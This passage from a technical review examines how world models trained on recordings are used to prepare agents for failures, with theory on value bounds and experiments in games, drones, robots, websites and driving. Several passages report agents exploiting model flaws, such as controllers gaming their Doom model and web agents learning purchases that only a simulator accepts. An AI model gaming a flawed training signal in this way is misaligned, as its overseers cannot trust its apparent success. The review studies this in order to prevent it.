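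In a simpler navigation task, the factored model had a higher mean squared error than the unfactored model on recorded situations (0.0023 against 0.0014), but a much lower error on new combinations (0.0033 against 0.0095). A test on data similar to the training data would therefore have favoured the model that generalised worse.

Both experiments made the world model's task much easier. The states were lists of coordinates instead of camera images, and Pitis and colleagues specified which variables affect which. The adjustment that produced the 84% also used knowledge of the task. A video model would have to discover the objects and their interactions from pixels, and Pitis and colleagues described both as open problems.

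### Causal models and changed conditions

A causal model consists of a graph of which variables affect which, together with the associated probabilities, and it predicts what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. In traffic recordings, for example, brake lights go with slowing cars. The correct causal model represents braking as the cause of the lights, so it predicts that a car with broken lights can still slow down. A model that has learned only the correlation may predict that a car with dark brake lights is not slowing down.

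Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model to be robust to a wide enough range of such changes. They consider local interventions, which change one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as moving an object or disabling a lamp, and random mixtures of these. An agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. If its regret is zero under all these changes, then in almost all decision problems one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the reward from the agent's choices. If its regret is small, one can reconstruct an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

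The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. If two interventions are mixed in the proportion 99 to 1, then 98 to 2, and so on, at some proportion a different decision becomes best. The old and new decisions have equal expected reward at that point. Each switching point therefore gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough of these equations determine both the probabilities and the graph.

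Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to compute the best policy for every such change, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. This is encouraging for training in a world model, but it assumes that the causal model is available. It doesn't imply that a network trained to predict recordings will learn one. Without further assumptions, observations of two correlated variables generally can't determine which causes the other, whatever learning method is used. Similarly, recordings from the fleet that always brakes fit several accounts of what braking does.

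The converse also assumes that the policies are told what has changed, whereas a car would have to detect for itself that the lights ahead are broken or the road is icy. The theorem about robust agents requires good performance under every local intervention. Avoiding a stopped vehicle at two distances and on a few new roads is therefore not enough to show that a car has a causal model of traffic.

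The original proofs cover only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so they leave out driving and robotics. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved that robust agents must learn the causal model even when their actions change the environment. They also show how to apply the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state.

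In practice, however, giving a world model the correct graph may not help much. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph on the same data. When the models could observe everything, the graph did not directly affect their errors in new conditions. It helped when they could observe only part of the environment and when the layout changed, which suggests that a graph is most useful when the model has to infer something it cannot observe.

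### What a wrong prediction can cost

The standard result on the cost of model errors is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far the value of a policy in the model, meaning its expected discounted reward, can differ from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, which they measure by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the model moves 1% of the probability from one outcome to another, then $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, because one outcome loses 0.01 and another gains it. The lemma is

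$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the real value, $\hat V$ the value in the model and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. Because it appears squared in the second term, errors in the transitions become much more costly as the agent plans further ahead.

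With correct rewards, 1% of the probability in the wrong place and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.02}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 99.$$

The highest possible value is 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr show that it overestimates the damage because it lets misplaced probability pile up without limit, even past 100%. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions of states still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so at least $0.99^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps. Their bound equals the original one multiplied by

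$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\epsilon_T/2},$$

and no smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions. For correct rewards and 1% of the probability in the wrong place, the two versions compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Even the tight bound allows an error of about half the highest possible value at a discount factor of 0.99. A driving example reaches this bound. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards, and its real risk of crashing is 1% per step. Its value is then about 50, but a world model that leaves out the crash predicts 100. Missing a small, constant risk of a failure from which the agent can't recover therefore causes the largest value error possible for a model error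 of that size.

A policy trained in the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the trained policy's return and underestimate the best policy's.

All of this assumes a limit on the error in every state and for every action. Training doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it reduces the average error on recorded steps, which may be tiny while the error in an unrecorded situation is huge. The lemma is also awkward to apply to video, because it compares the probabilities of exact next states. Two models that show the same crash in slightly different shades of grey could count as disagreeing completely. For video models, it makes more sense to compare a summary, such as whether there was a collision.

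### When the model ranks policies in the wrong order

An error in value matters to the agent only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose a car approaching a stationary vehicle can brake, which earns 8 points, or continue, which earns 10 points if it gets past and −40 if it collides. If the collision probability is $p$, continuing is worth

$$10(1-p) - 40p = 10 - 50p.$$

At the true probability of 0.30, continuing is worth −5 and braking is worth 8, so the car should brake. If the world model predicts a probability of 0.02, continuing appears to be worth 9, and an agent trained in this model learns to continue. It expects one point more than it would get for braking but actually gets 13 fewer. The ranking flips at $p = 0.04$, where both actions are worth 8.

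The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to the harm it causes. A prediction of 0.10 would be wrong by 20 percentage points, but the agent would still brake because the estimated value of continuing would be 5. Improving a prediction from 0.02 to 0.03 would not change the agent's choice.

Average accuracy would not reveal the problem either. If such situations made up 0.03% of the data, the error of 28 percentage points would add less than 0.01 of a percentage point to the average. Further practice in the model would only make the agent more likely to continue, because continuing keeps leading to good results in the model. A policy with thousands of possible manoeuvres will tend to settle on those whose value the model overestimates most, even if the model underestimates just as many others.

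*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a reversed ranking the definition of exploitation. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under the real transitions $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ for its value in the world model $T'$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In the driving example, $\pi$ is braking and $\pi'$ is continuing.

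The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to it. On such a set, a world model and reality are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares gradients, the directions in which small changes to the policy raise its value fastest. A driver who continues with probability $q$ earns $8 - 13q$ in reality and $8 + q$ in the model, so increasing $q$ raises the modelled value but lowers the real one. With many states, the policy can change in many directions, and unless the two gradients point exactly the same way, at least one of these directions has the same effect. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the formula for the value implies that the two rankings agree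 everywhere.

This result still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, and for the set of all almost deterministic policies.

Still, the theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. The difference in value may be negligible, and the pair may never arise in training. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions. A neural network with fewer parameters than there are independent choices can't represent every small change to its policy, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to most policies that engineers train. Those policies could also be unsafe, since Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers learned to exploit flaws in their model of *Doom*.

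In the related problem of reward hacking, the reward function is wrong instead of the transitions. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies allows some imperfect reward function that never reverses the true ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee doesn't carry over to world models, so a designer who chooses from a short list of policies can't count on it to avoid exploitation. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, another never earns it, and the third earns it in only one of the states. Every possible world model therefore ranks them in the same order, so no model can be both safe and different in its ranking.

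The counterexample shows that some lists have no useful but imperfect model. It does not show that short lists lead to exploitation, which is impossible in the counterexample. Whether a particular model is safe for a particular list is a separate question.

The paper also asks when serious reversals are impossible. It calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if two policies are in the wrong order and differ in value by more than $\varepsilon$ both in reality and in the model. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, which is half of Lobel and Parr's $\epsilon_T$. With rewards between 0 and 1, there is no such pair as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

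$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which here gives 10. Because of the square root, planning ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

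Requiring both differences to exceed $\varepsilon$ can make a dangerous reversal look mild. In the driving example, continuing looks better by only 1 point in the model, so the example counts as a reversal of at most 1 point even though the agent loses 13 points. Within the safe horizon, the agent can lose no more than $2\varepsilon$, because the model's error in the value of any policy is at most $\varepsilon$. But engineers can calculate the safe horizon only if they know $\delta$, the model's worst error, and they don't know it for unrecorded failures.

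### Remedies that discourage unfamiliar states

The most direct way to limit errors that grow with the horizon is to keep imagined rollouts short. Under the version of Lobel and Parr's bound for a fixed number of steps, a model that puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at each step can cause an error of at most 0.1 out of 5 points over five steps, but about 37 out of 100 over a hundred steps.

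Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), stops each imagined rollout after a few steps and trains the policy on a mixture of real and imagined steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), imagined steps often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model is accurate enough, but the real ones are still essential for checking the model's errors. *When to Trust Your Model* found that even single-step rollouts can help considerably.

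Short rollouts limit the errors partly by keeping the agent close to the recordings. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the recordings determine both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts begin, and that longer rollouts can move further from them. In a navigation task from Pitis and colleagues, the recordings followed an L-shaped path in a square, but the best route was the diagonal. Rollouts of five random steps from the recorded states did not cover the middle of the square, which the agent had to cross.

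The same limitation affects failures that take time to develop. If a model predicts ten frames per second, five steps cover half a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 7 m in that time, so a rollout that starts 30 m from an obstacle ends well before the collision. Starting the rollout from a recorded near-crash, as Ketz and Pilly did, avoids this problem because the failure is only a few steps away, but it works only for failures that someone has recorded.

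Another remedy is to penalise the agent wherever the model is uncertain. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe this as the typical response to exploitation and cite MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020. MOPO replaces the predicted reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty about taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the braking example, a penalty of more than 1 point on continuing would be enough to make the agent brake. A related method, MOReL, sends the agent to a state it can't leave whenever it takes a step that is too uncertain.

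Engineers often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of world models trained separately on the same data. The models' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful, and disagreement suggests that the data give the predictions little support. If one of five models predicted a collision probability of 0.12, the expected value of continuing under that model would be 4, and an agent that relied on the most pessimistic model would brake.

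But the models can agree and still be wrong. Five models trained on data from the fleet of cautious cars could all learn to treat stationary vehicles as harmless. They would all predict a probability of 0.02, so the penalty would be close to zero and the agent would continue.

Even when the penalty works, it can stop the agent from learning what failure training is meant to teach. Suppose another car cuts in so suddenly that braking leads to a minor collision worth −10, while swerving into an empty lane is worth 5. If the recordings contain hardly any swerves, the model's predictions about them will be uncertain. A penalty of 20 points would reduce the value of swerving to −15, and the agent would learn to brake and accept the collision. MOReL could have a similar effect by ending the imagined episode before the agent finds out that it can recover. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue more generally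 that pessimism improves robustness but limits exploration and generalisation.

Weakening the penalty is a poor solution because it also lets the agent exploit the model more. Uncertainty alone can't distinguish a useful emergency manoeuvre from one that succeeds only because the model is wrong, so telling them apart requires new information.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore use uncertainty to decide where to correct the model. Their method, RENEW, generates pairs of imagined sequences from states where an ensemble's predictions disagree and collects judgments of which sequence is more physically plausible. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred sequence more likely. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such judgments raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were chosen without regard to uncertainty. Learning from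 judgments alone took about a million of them, made by a program with access to the true dynamics, to match the accuracy that a model reached with 1,000 real transitions.

People can easily spot an agent that passes through a wall, but a wrong probability is much harder to see. If a car would hit an obstacle 30% of the time in reality but does so only 2% of the time in the world model, a video of the car hitting the obstacle and a video of it squeezing past may both look plausible, and viewers can't tell from either that the collision rate is wrong. Real trials would expose the error quickly, if anyone could run them safely, because the chance of ten attempts without a collision would be less than 3%.

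## Controlled experiments with unseen levels, layouts, dynamics and hazards

In games and hand-built simulators, researchers can cheaply test agents on unseen levels, layouts, dynamics and hazards without hurting anyone. If they also train a rival method on the recordings used to build the world model, they can see whether practice in the world model gives any benefit beyond the recordings themselves.

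### Unseen game levels

Procgen is a set of video games with randomly generated levels, so there are always new levels with the same rules. For each of seven Procgen games, Güzel and colleagues recorded a million steps on 200 levels, a third from expert agents, a third from half-trained ones and a third from random play. They tested on levels outside that set. Their world model is a diffusion model that generates the next frame from the last four frames and actions. A second network predicts the reward and the end of the game.

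An imagined "level" in this experiment is only a recorded frame to start from and a number of steps to run, between 5 and 22. The method doesn't draw new maps. Half of the time it tries a random frame and length, and otherwise it replays a stored pair, favouring those with a high score:

$$\text{score}(s_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\max(0, \delta_k), \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k).$$

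$V$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward, so $\delta_k$ is positive when a step turns out better than the agent expected. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later surprises. A start scores close to zero if the agent has mastered it, or if the agent always dies from there and has come to expect it. The rule would therefore neglect a hazard that the agent never survives.

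Güzel and colleagues trained six offline methods that don't use a world model on the same million steps. They also trained agents in the world model with random starts and lengths. The scores on unseen levels are averages over three training runs.

| Game | Best of the six methods without a world model | World model, random starts | World model, prioritised starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
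| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |
| Average | 3.97 | 4.03 | 4.99 |

Prioritised practice beat the best rival method in every game, by 17% in CoinRun and by almost 50% in Jumper. But practice from random starts was no better on average than the best method without a world model. (Picking the best of six rivals for each game slightly overstates their performance, but simple imitation of the recorded actions alone averages 3.91.) Almost all of the gain therefore came from choosing where to practise rather than from having a simulator.

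It's less clear why the choice helped. In CoinRun, the replay favoured longer rollouts after about four million steps, so part of the gain may come from practising over longer stretches. Setting every rollout to the maximum length would test this, but the fixed-length control used 15 steps. The tables also give scores only for unseen levels, so we can't tell whether the agent's score drops less on new levels or the agent plays better on all levels.

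### New obstacle layouts for a drone

In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) kept the training method fixed and varied the layouts. Their four-rotor drone receives depth images and has to cross a room containing five upright panels. They used DreamerV3, a popular design that trains the policy on the world model's compressed states instead of on generated images.

One drone trained with a single layout and another with five. A third trained with panel positions from a Sobol sequence, which spreads them more evenly than random sampling does, and a fourth with independent random positions. Zanatta and colleagues then flew each policy 200 times in each setting, and also in a room with ten obstacles where no drone had trained. The table gives the percentage of flights that reached the goal.

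| Training layouts | One layout | Five layouts | Evenly spread | Independent random | Ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 99.5 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Five layouts | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread | 97.0 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Independent random | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

The drone trained on one layout flew nearly perfectly in that layout but crashed in about a quarter of flights when the panels were in different positions. Training on five layouts prevented most of these crashes but made no difference in the room with ten obstacles, where only training on continuously varied positions helped.

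Zanatta and colleagues suggest that the most random training did worse than the evenly spread kind because too much variability hampers the policy's learning. The data don't establish this, because the difference between 72% and 67% has a standard error of about 4.6 points with 200 flights each, and the table reports a single evaluated run. The 17.5-point gap between training on one layout and on evenly spread layouts is 3.7 standard errors, so chance in the test flights is unlikely to explain it, although the gap could still change with another training run.

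Before policy training, the world model trained on independent random positions made the best predictions across layouts, but its policy wasn't the most successful. This fits the theoretical argument that average prediction error doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do.

For comparison, Zanatta and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard model-free reinforcement-learning algorithm. After a million steps, as many as the world-model agents took, the PPO agents never reached the goal. They needed between 1.9 and 7.5 million steps to match the world-model agents. After 15 million they were ahead in all four settings, by 0.1 points with one layout and 10.4 points with five. The world models had also learned from flights recorded beforehand, so they saved less real data than these figures imply. Each agent was compared only on the layouts it trained on, so the results show that the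 world model speeds up learning, but not that it improves generalisation.

All four policies then flew a physical drone through a corridor with five panels, and each succeeded all three times. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the policy trained on one layout failed all three times, while the others succeeded every time. Depth images probably made this easier because they leave out colour and texture, so an unfamiliar object looks like any other nearby surface.

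### Adversaries that design the practice

Random variation wastes effort on situations that the world model already predicts well. Li and Leonetti, in *Adversarial Curriculum Generation for World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second network, the editor, to alter maps in MiniGrid, a simple grid world with walls, keys, doors and lava. The editor changes up to half of the cells in an 8-by-8 map and earns a reward if the world model predicts badly there, if the map is solvable and if it differs from earlier ones. An agent then moves at random through the edited map in the actual game, and the world model learns from the resulting data. The editor thus determines which real data are collected, and no policy is trained inside the world model.

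Li and Leonetti held out 15 more complex maps and measured the world model's prediction error on them, averaged over five runs. The error fell fastest with the editor. Random edits eventually reached a similar error but needed substantially more data. The error fell slowest when the data came from random play on the 15 maps themselves, because a random player seldom reaches the doors and keys that matter. When they removed the reward for novelty, the editor kept producing similar maps and the error ended up higher. This supports the concern that a search for hard cases can get stuck on a few of them.

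Predicting well on new maps was easier here than it would be on a road. The world model receives only a small window around the agent, and nothing outside that window affects the outcome of an action. A new map is therefore a new arrangement of familiar pieces, which is when factored dynamics allow correct prediction. The experiment measured only prediction error, so it doesn't show whether an agent would perform better.

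Hill (2025), in *Learning an Adversarial World Model for Automated Curriculum Generation in MARL*, trained an opponent to design enemy units for a team of four defenders. Hill calls the opponent a world model, but it generates challenges and doesn't predict observations. Defenders trained against it learned to spread out across several lanes, with a usage rate of 92.6%, compared with 13.2% for defenders trained against random attacks. The comparisons are only with random play and random opponents, so they don't show how the defenders would perform against an unfamiliar attacker, and their tactics may work only against the opponent they trained against.

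### Changed dynamics

A heavier robot in a familiar room poses a different problem, because the same push moves it less. In *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) asked whether training only on recordings from one unchanged robot could prepare a policy for such changes.

1. They train a world model on the recordings to predict the change in the robot's state, $\delta_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$.
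2. While the policy trains, they multiply each component of that change by a random factor, so that $s_{t+1} = s_t + z \odot \delta_t$. A factor of 0.7 on a speed means that the robot gains 30% less speed than predicted.
3. They give the policy the factors $z$ as an extra input, so it can learn to act differently for different factors.
4. In the test, nobody knows $z$. The robot fits a simple linear model to the changes it has observed so far in the episode, and divides that model's forecast by the world model's to estimate the factors.

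The linear model became accurate in fewer than 100 steps, so the robot could adapt within a single episode and without seeing any reward.

Ball and colleagues tested this on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They varied the mass of the body and the damping of its movements, in 49 combinations for HalfCheetah and 25 for Walker2d. The baseline was MOPO, the method that penalises uncertain predictions, trained on the same recordings. With recordings from agents of mixed skill, the average score rose from 3,447 to 3,948 for HalfCheetah and from 946 to 1,317 for Walker2d. The improvement was statistically significant in five of the eight pairings of robot and data set, and largest when the recordings included expert behaviour (from 1,062 to 2,521 for Walker2d).

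The method also helped a four-legged robot with one disabled leg, raising its score from 1,370 to 1,680. A robot trained on random factors but assuming no change at test time scored 1,572, so the training accounts for 202 of the 310 points gained and estimating the factors for the other 108. With two disabled legs, the score rose only from 700 to 795. When Ball and colleagues changed the size of HalfCheetah's limbs, estimating the factors lowered the score. With larger limbs, it fell from 5,194 to 4,968. They suggest that rescaling may be unable to represent such changes, or that a linear model was too simple.

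The first explanation matters for failure training because rescaling can turn a prediction for a light robot into a fair prediction for a heavy one, but it can't add an event that the model leaves out. For example, if a world model predicts that a car will pass through an obstacle, multiplying the car's movement by 0.7 slows the car but doesn't add the missing collision.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds a neural network to DreamerV3 that estimates hidden conditions, such as gravity or friction, from a short window of observations and actions. In unseen settings, the resulting agents scored up to 96.4% higher than agents without information about the conditions, and often beat agents that were given the true values. But they trained in many different settings, whereas Ball and colleagues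 had recordings from only one, so the result supports training on varied real experience as much as training in imagination.

### Hazards that people label in advance

An agent that correctly predicts a new situation can still fail to identify it as dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) introduced ReQueST, which gets this information from people before the agent acts. The method first trains a world model on recorded behaviour. An optimiser then uses the model to generate imagined sequences that would be informative to label, for instance because several reward models disagree about them. People label what is good and what is unsafe, the reward models learn from these labels, and the agent uses the learned rewards to choose its actions. In the original experiments, with simulated users in a navigation task and a car-racing game, the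 learned rewards generalised to starting conditions that differed from those in training.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz and colleagues trained an agent in a three-dimensional game using real human labellers. Training involved about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning normally requires. That amount could fall close to zero if the people who make the recordings can avoid accidents.

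That figure counts unsafe acts, including those that training requires. It doesn't measure success on hazards missing from the recordings. But ReQueST does reduce what the world model has to learn, because people can also label states that are nearly unsafe. Someone who sees the agent approach a drop can mark the edge as dangerous, so the model never has to simulate the fall. This won't work for dangers that people can't recognise from the images, such as a weak floor.

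### Software agents in simulated websites

Agents that use websites face a similar problem, since some purchases and deletions can't be undone. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the website with a language model trained on recorded interactions. The system, DreamGym, receives the agent's action, the history, the task and a few similar past steps. It writes out its reasoning, then generates the next page and the reward. It also generates variations of tasks on which the agent succeeds about half the time.

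Chen and colleagues tested agents in two environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is feasible: WebShop, where an agent buys a product that meets a description, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Agents that practised only in the simulation did worse than agents with 80,000 real steps in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 3.7 percentage points on average. With 5,000 real steps added at the end, they did better than the fully real training in 9 of 12. On WebArena-Lite, a set of realistic websites, practice in simulation won every comparison, but the success rates were only 9.1% to 14.5%. (The paper's text gives figures above 30%, which its results table contradicts.)

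The table lists the simulated training as using no real data, but the simulator itself was trained on recordings. A fairer comparison is with a method that learns from recordings directly. On WebShop, imitation learning on 20,000 recorded steps reached 32% to 35%, while an agent trained in a simulator built from 10,000 recorded steps exceeded 50%. Some of that advantage may come from information about online shops in the language model's earlier training data.

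An agent trained on WebShop did better on WebArena than a model trained by imitation on WebArena itself. But performance fell sharply when agents moved from websites to ALFWorld.

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, studied what language agents learn from a simulator's mistakes. They trained some agents in a public simulator of WebShop and others in WebShop itself, then tested them on 200 tasks. After 150 updates, the success rate was 56.5% with the simulator and 63.5% with the real environment. Three schedules that began with 30 updates in the real environment and then mixed the two reached 64.5% to 68.5%. The best of these is 2.5 points above the best result at any stage of training only in WebShop, but with 200 tasks the standard error of each figure is more than 3 points. The mixed schedules used less real interaction, but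 they may not have produced a better agent.

Mao and colleagues found the simulator's errors by repeating the agents' simulated actions in the real environment. Between updates 30 and 75 of purely simulated training, false successes, which are purchases that worked only in the simulator, rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The policy was learning to make purchases that the simulator wrongly accepted, which is model exploitation. In a related experiment, correcting the false successes in half of the task groups raised the final success rate from 45.0% to 60.5%. In ALFWorld, however, false failures outnumbered false successes by 97 to 45, so language-model simulators aren't always too optimistic.

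Some software failures don't require a learned simulator. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes 24,510 error messages, collected from 177,700 software tool responses and sorted into eight families. A simple rule inserts these errors into the agent's training and weights rare and common families equally. When a failure consists of an error message, such a rule is more dependable than a world model's prediction. A world model becomes useful when the consequences of the failure depend on what the agent does next.

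### Which variations transfer

The evidence for generalisation is strongest for new layouts. Drones, game-playing agents and a grid-world model all worked on arrangements absent from their training data. In each case, the rules stayed the same and familiar objects appeared in new places. Agents also generalise to changes in dynamics, provided that the changes resemble the variations in training.

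Ordinary diversity explains much of this. Varied layouts raised the drone's success among ten obstacles by up to 17.5 points, although nobody had searched for layouts that made it crash. Random factors produced about two thirds of the gain for the robot with one disabled leg, and random edits in MiniGrid eventually did as well as the adversary. Procgen is the exception, but its recordings already covered 200 levels, so random practice may have had little left to add. An experiment on chosen failures therefore needs a control group that gets the same amount of random practice, which the stopped-car experiment lacked.

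There is less evidence about appearance. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues used a world model to protect an agent from corrupted sensors. Their system measures how far each combination of readings departs from the model's prediction and ignores the sensors that cause the surprise. In the CARLA driving simulator, it kept rewards higher than the baselines did as sensors failed, though at least one sensor always worked. The agent had trained with sensors missing at random, but not with these faults. The system might also discard readings that show a real hazard, such as a stopped car, because hazards are surprising too.

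None of these experiments completely held out a type of accident. The drone met new obstacles, but hitting one is the same type of accident as hitting a panel. A strict test in MiniGrid would remove lava from every training map and add it only for testing. A world model trained from scratch could not predict that lava kills the agent, however many of the training maps it had seen. That information would have to come from another source, such as human labels or a model pretrained on other data.

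## Driving simulators: training on generated hazards

Driving researchers have mostly done the opposite of a held-out test: they generate extra collisions and add them to the training. Ketz and Pilly had to stage their stopped car and record it. Most of the later methods start from recordings of uneventful driving and alter them by program, which can produce thousands of dangerous cases cheaply. They follow three designs:

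- A learned traffic model bends another car's path towards the agent.
- The agent practises by reinforcement learning inside a learned model that predicts what follows from its plans.
- The planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path, learns from counterfactual versions of its own driving in which it chose badly.

In all three, a hand-written rule defines a collision, usually as an overlap between two shapes. The learned part has to predict where everything will be, but not the effects of an impact.

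### Other cars that steer into the agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, trained driving agents against an attacker that adapts to them.

1. They loaded 500 real traffic scenes of nine seconds each into MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator, and set 100 of them aside for testing.
2. They chose one other vehicle in each scene as the attacker. A network trained to forecast traffic looked at the first second and proposed 32 paths for this vehicle, each with a probability.
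3. They compared these paths with the agent's five most recent drives through the scene and picked the path with the highest score.
4. MetaDrive replayed the scene with this attack, and the agent learned from the new drive by model-free reinforcement learning.

The score of path $i$ is

$$p_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j\, c_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the path and $q_j$ the probability of the agent's drive $j$ under its policy. The factor $c_{ij}$ is 0 if the two vehicles never touch and $0.99^k$ if they first touch at step $k$. An attack takes about 3 seconds to generate, compared with 153 for the earlier method STRIVE, so the attacks can keep up with the agent as it improves.

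The network only predicts how the attacker might drive. MetaDrive computes what happens next, so CAT has a learned model of traffic but no world model.

The attacks also have to stay realistic. Zhang and colleagues write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\, J(\pi, f),$$

where $f$ is the behaviour of the traffic and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of behaviours that real traffic might show. Without this limit, the most effective attacker would be a car that rams the agent from any direction, and the agent could learn little except not to set off. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, make a similar point about simulated data in general, which need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic.

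CAT enforces the limit only loosely. A network trained on real traffic generates the 32 paths, but a path that never touches the agent scores zero, so a path that causes a crash outranks one that doesn't, even if the first has a probability of 0.1% and the second 50%. The attacker also follows its path whatever the agent does, while a human driver would often brake.

The table gives results on the 100 test scenes, with the recorded traffic and with attacks generated against each trained agent.

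| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks written as rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks adapted to the agent (CAT) | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Training on CAT's generated attacks lowers the crash rate under attack by 15 percentage points. Training on simple rule-based attacks lowers it by 13, and the 2-point difference is within the spread that Zhang and colleagues report. CAT's clearer advantage is that its agent still makes progress, while the agent trained on rule-based attacks becomes overcautious.

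The fall in crashes with recorded traffic is better evidence of generalisation than the result under attack, because nobody designed the recorded traffic to cause crashes. An agent that crashes in 13% of nine-second scenes is still far from competent.

### Reinforcement learning inside a learned driving model

*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy in a video world model and tests it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses rules to grade the path a policy plans for the next few seconds of a recorded real scene. The score, out of 100, is an average of the marks for progress, comfort and similar qualities, multiplied by the marks for avoiding serious faults such as collisions and leaving the road. One serious fault can therefore reduce a scene's score to zero.

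1. They start with Epona, a diffusion model that generates driving video, and train it to produce each frame in one step instead of 100. This cuts the time per frame from about 2 seconds to 0.03.
2. For each scene they take a library of 8,192 paths and keep those that end near the human driver's path: within 10 m along the road, 5 m to the side and 20 degrees of heading. They select 256 of these.
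3. NAVSIM's rule-based simulator grades the selected paths, and a reward model learns to predict the grades from the world model's compressed predictions.
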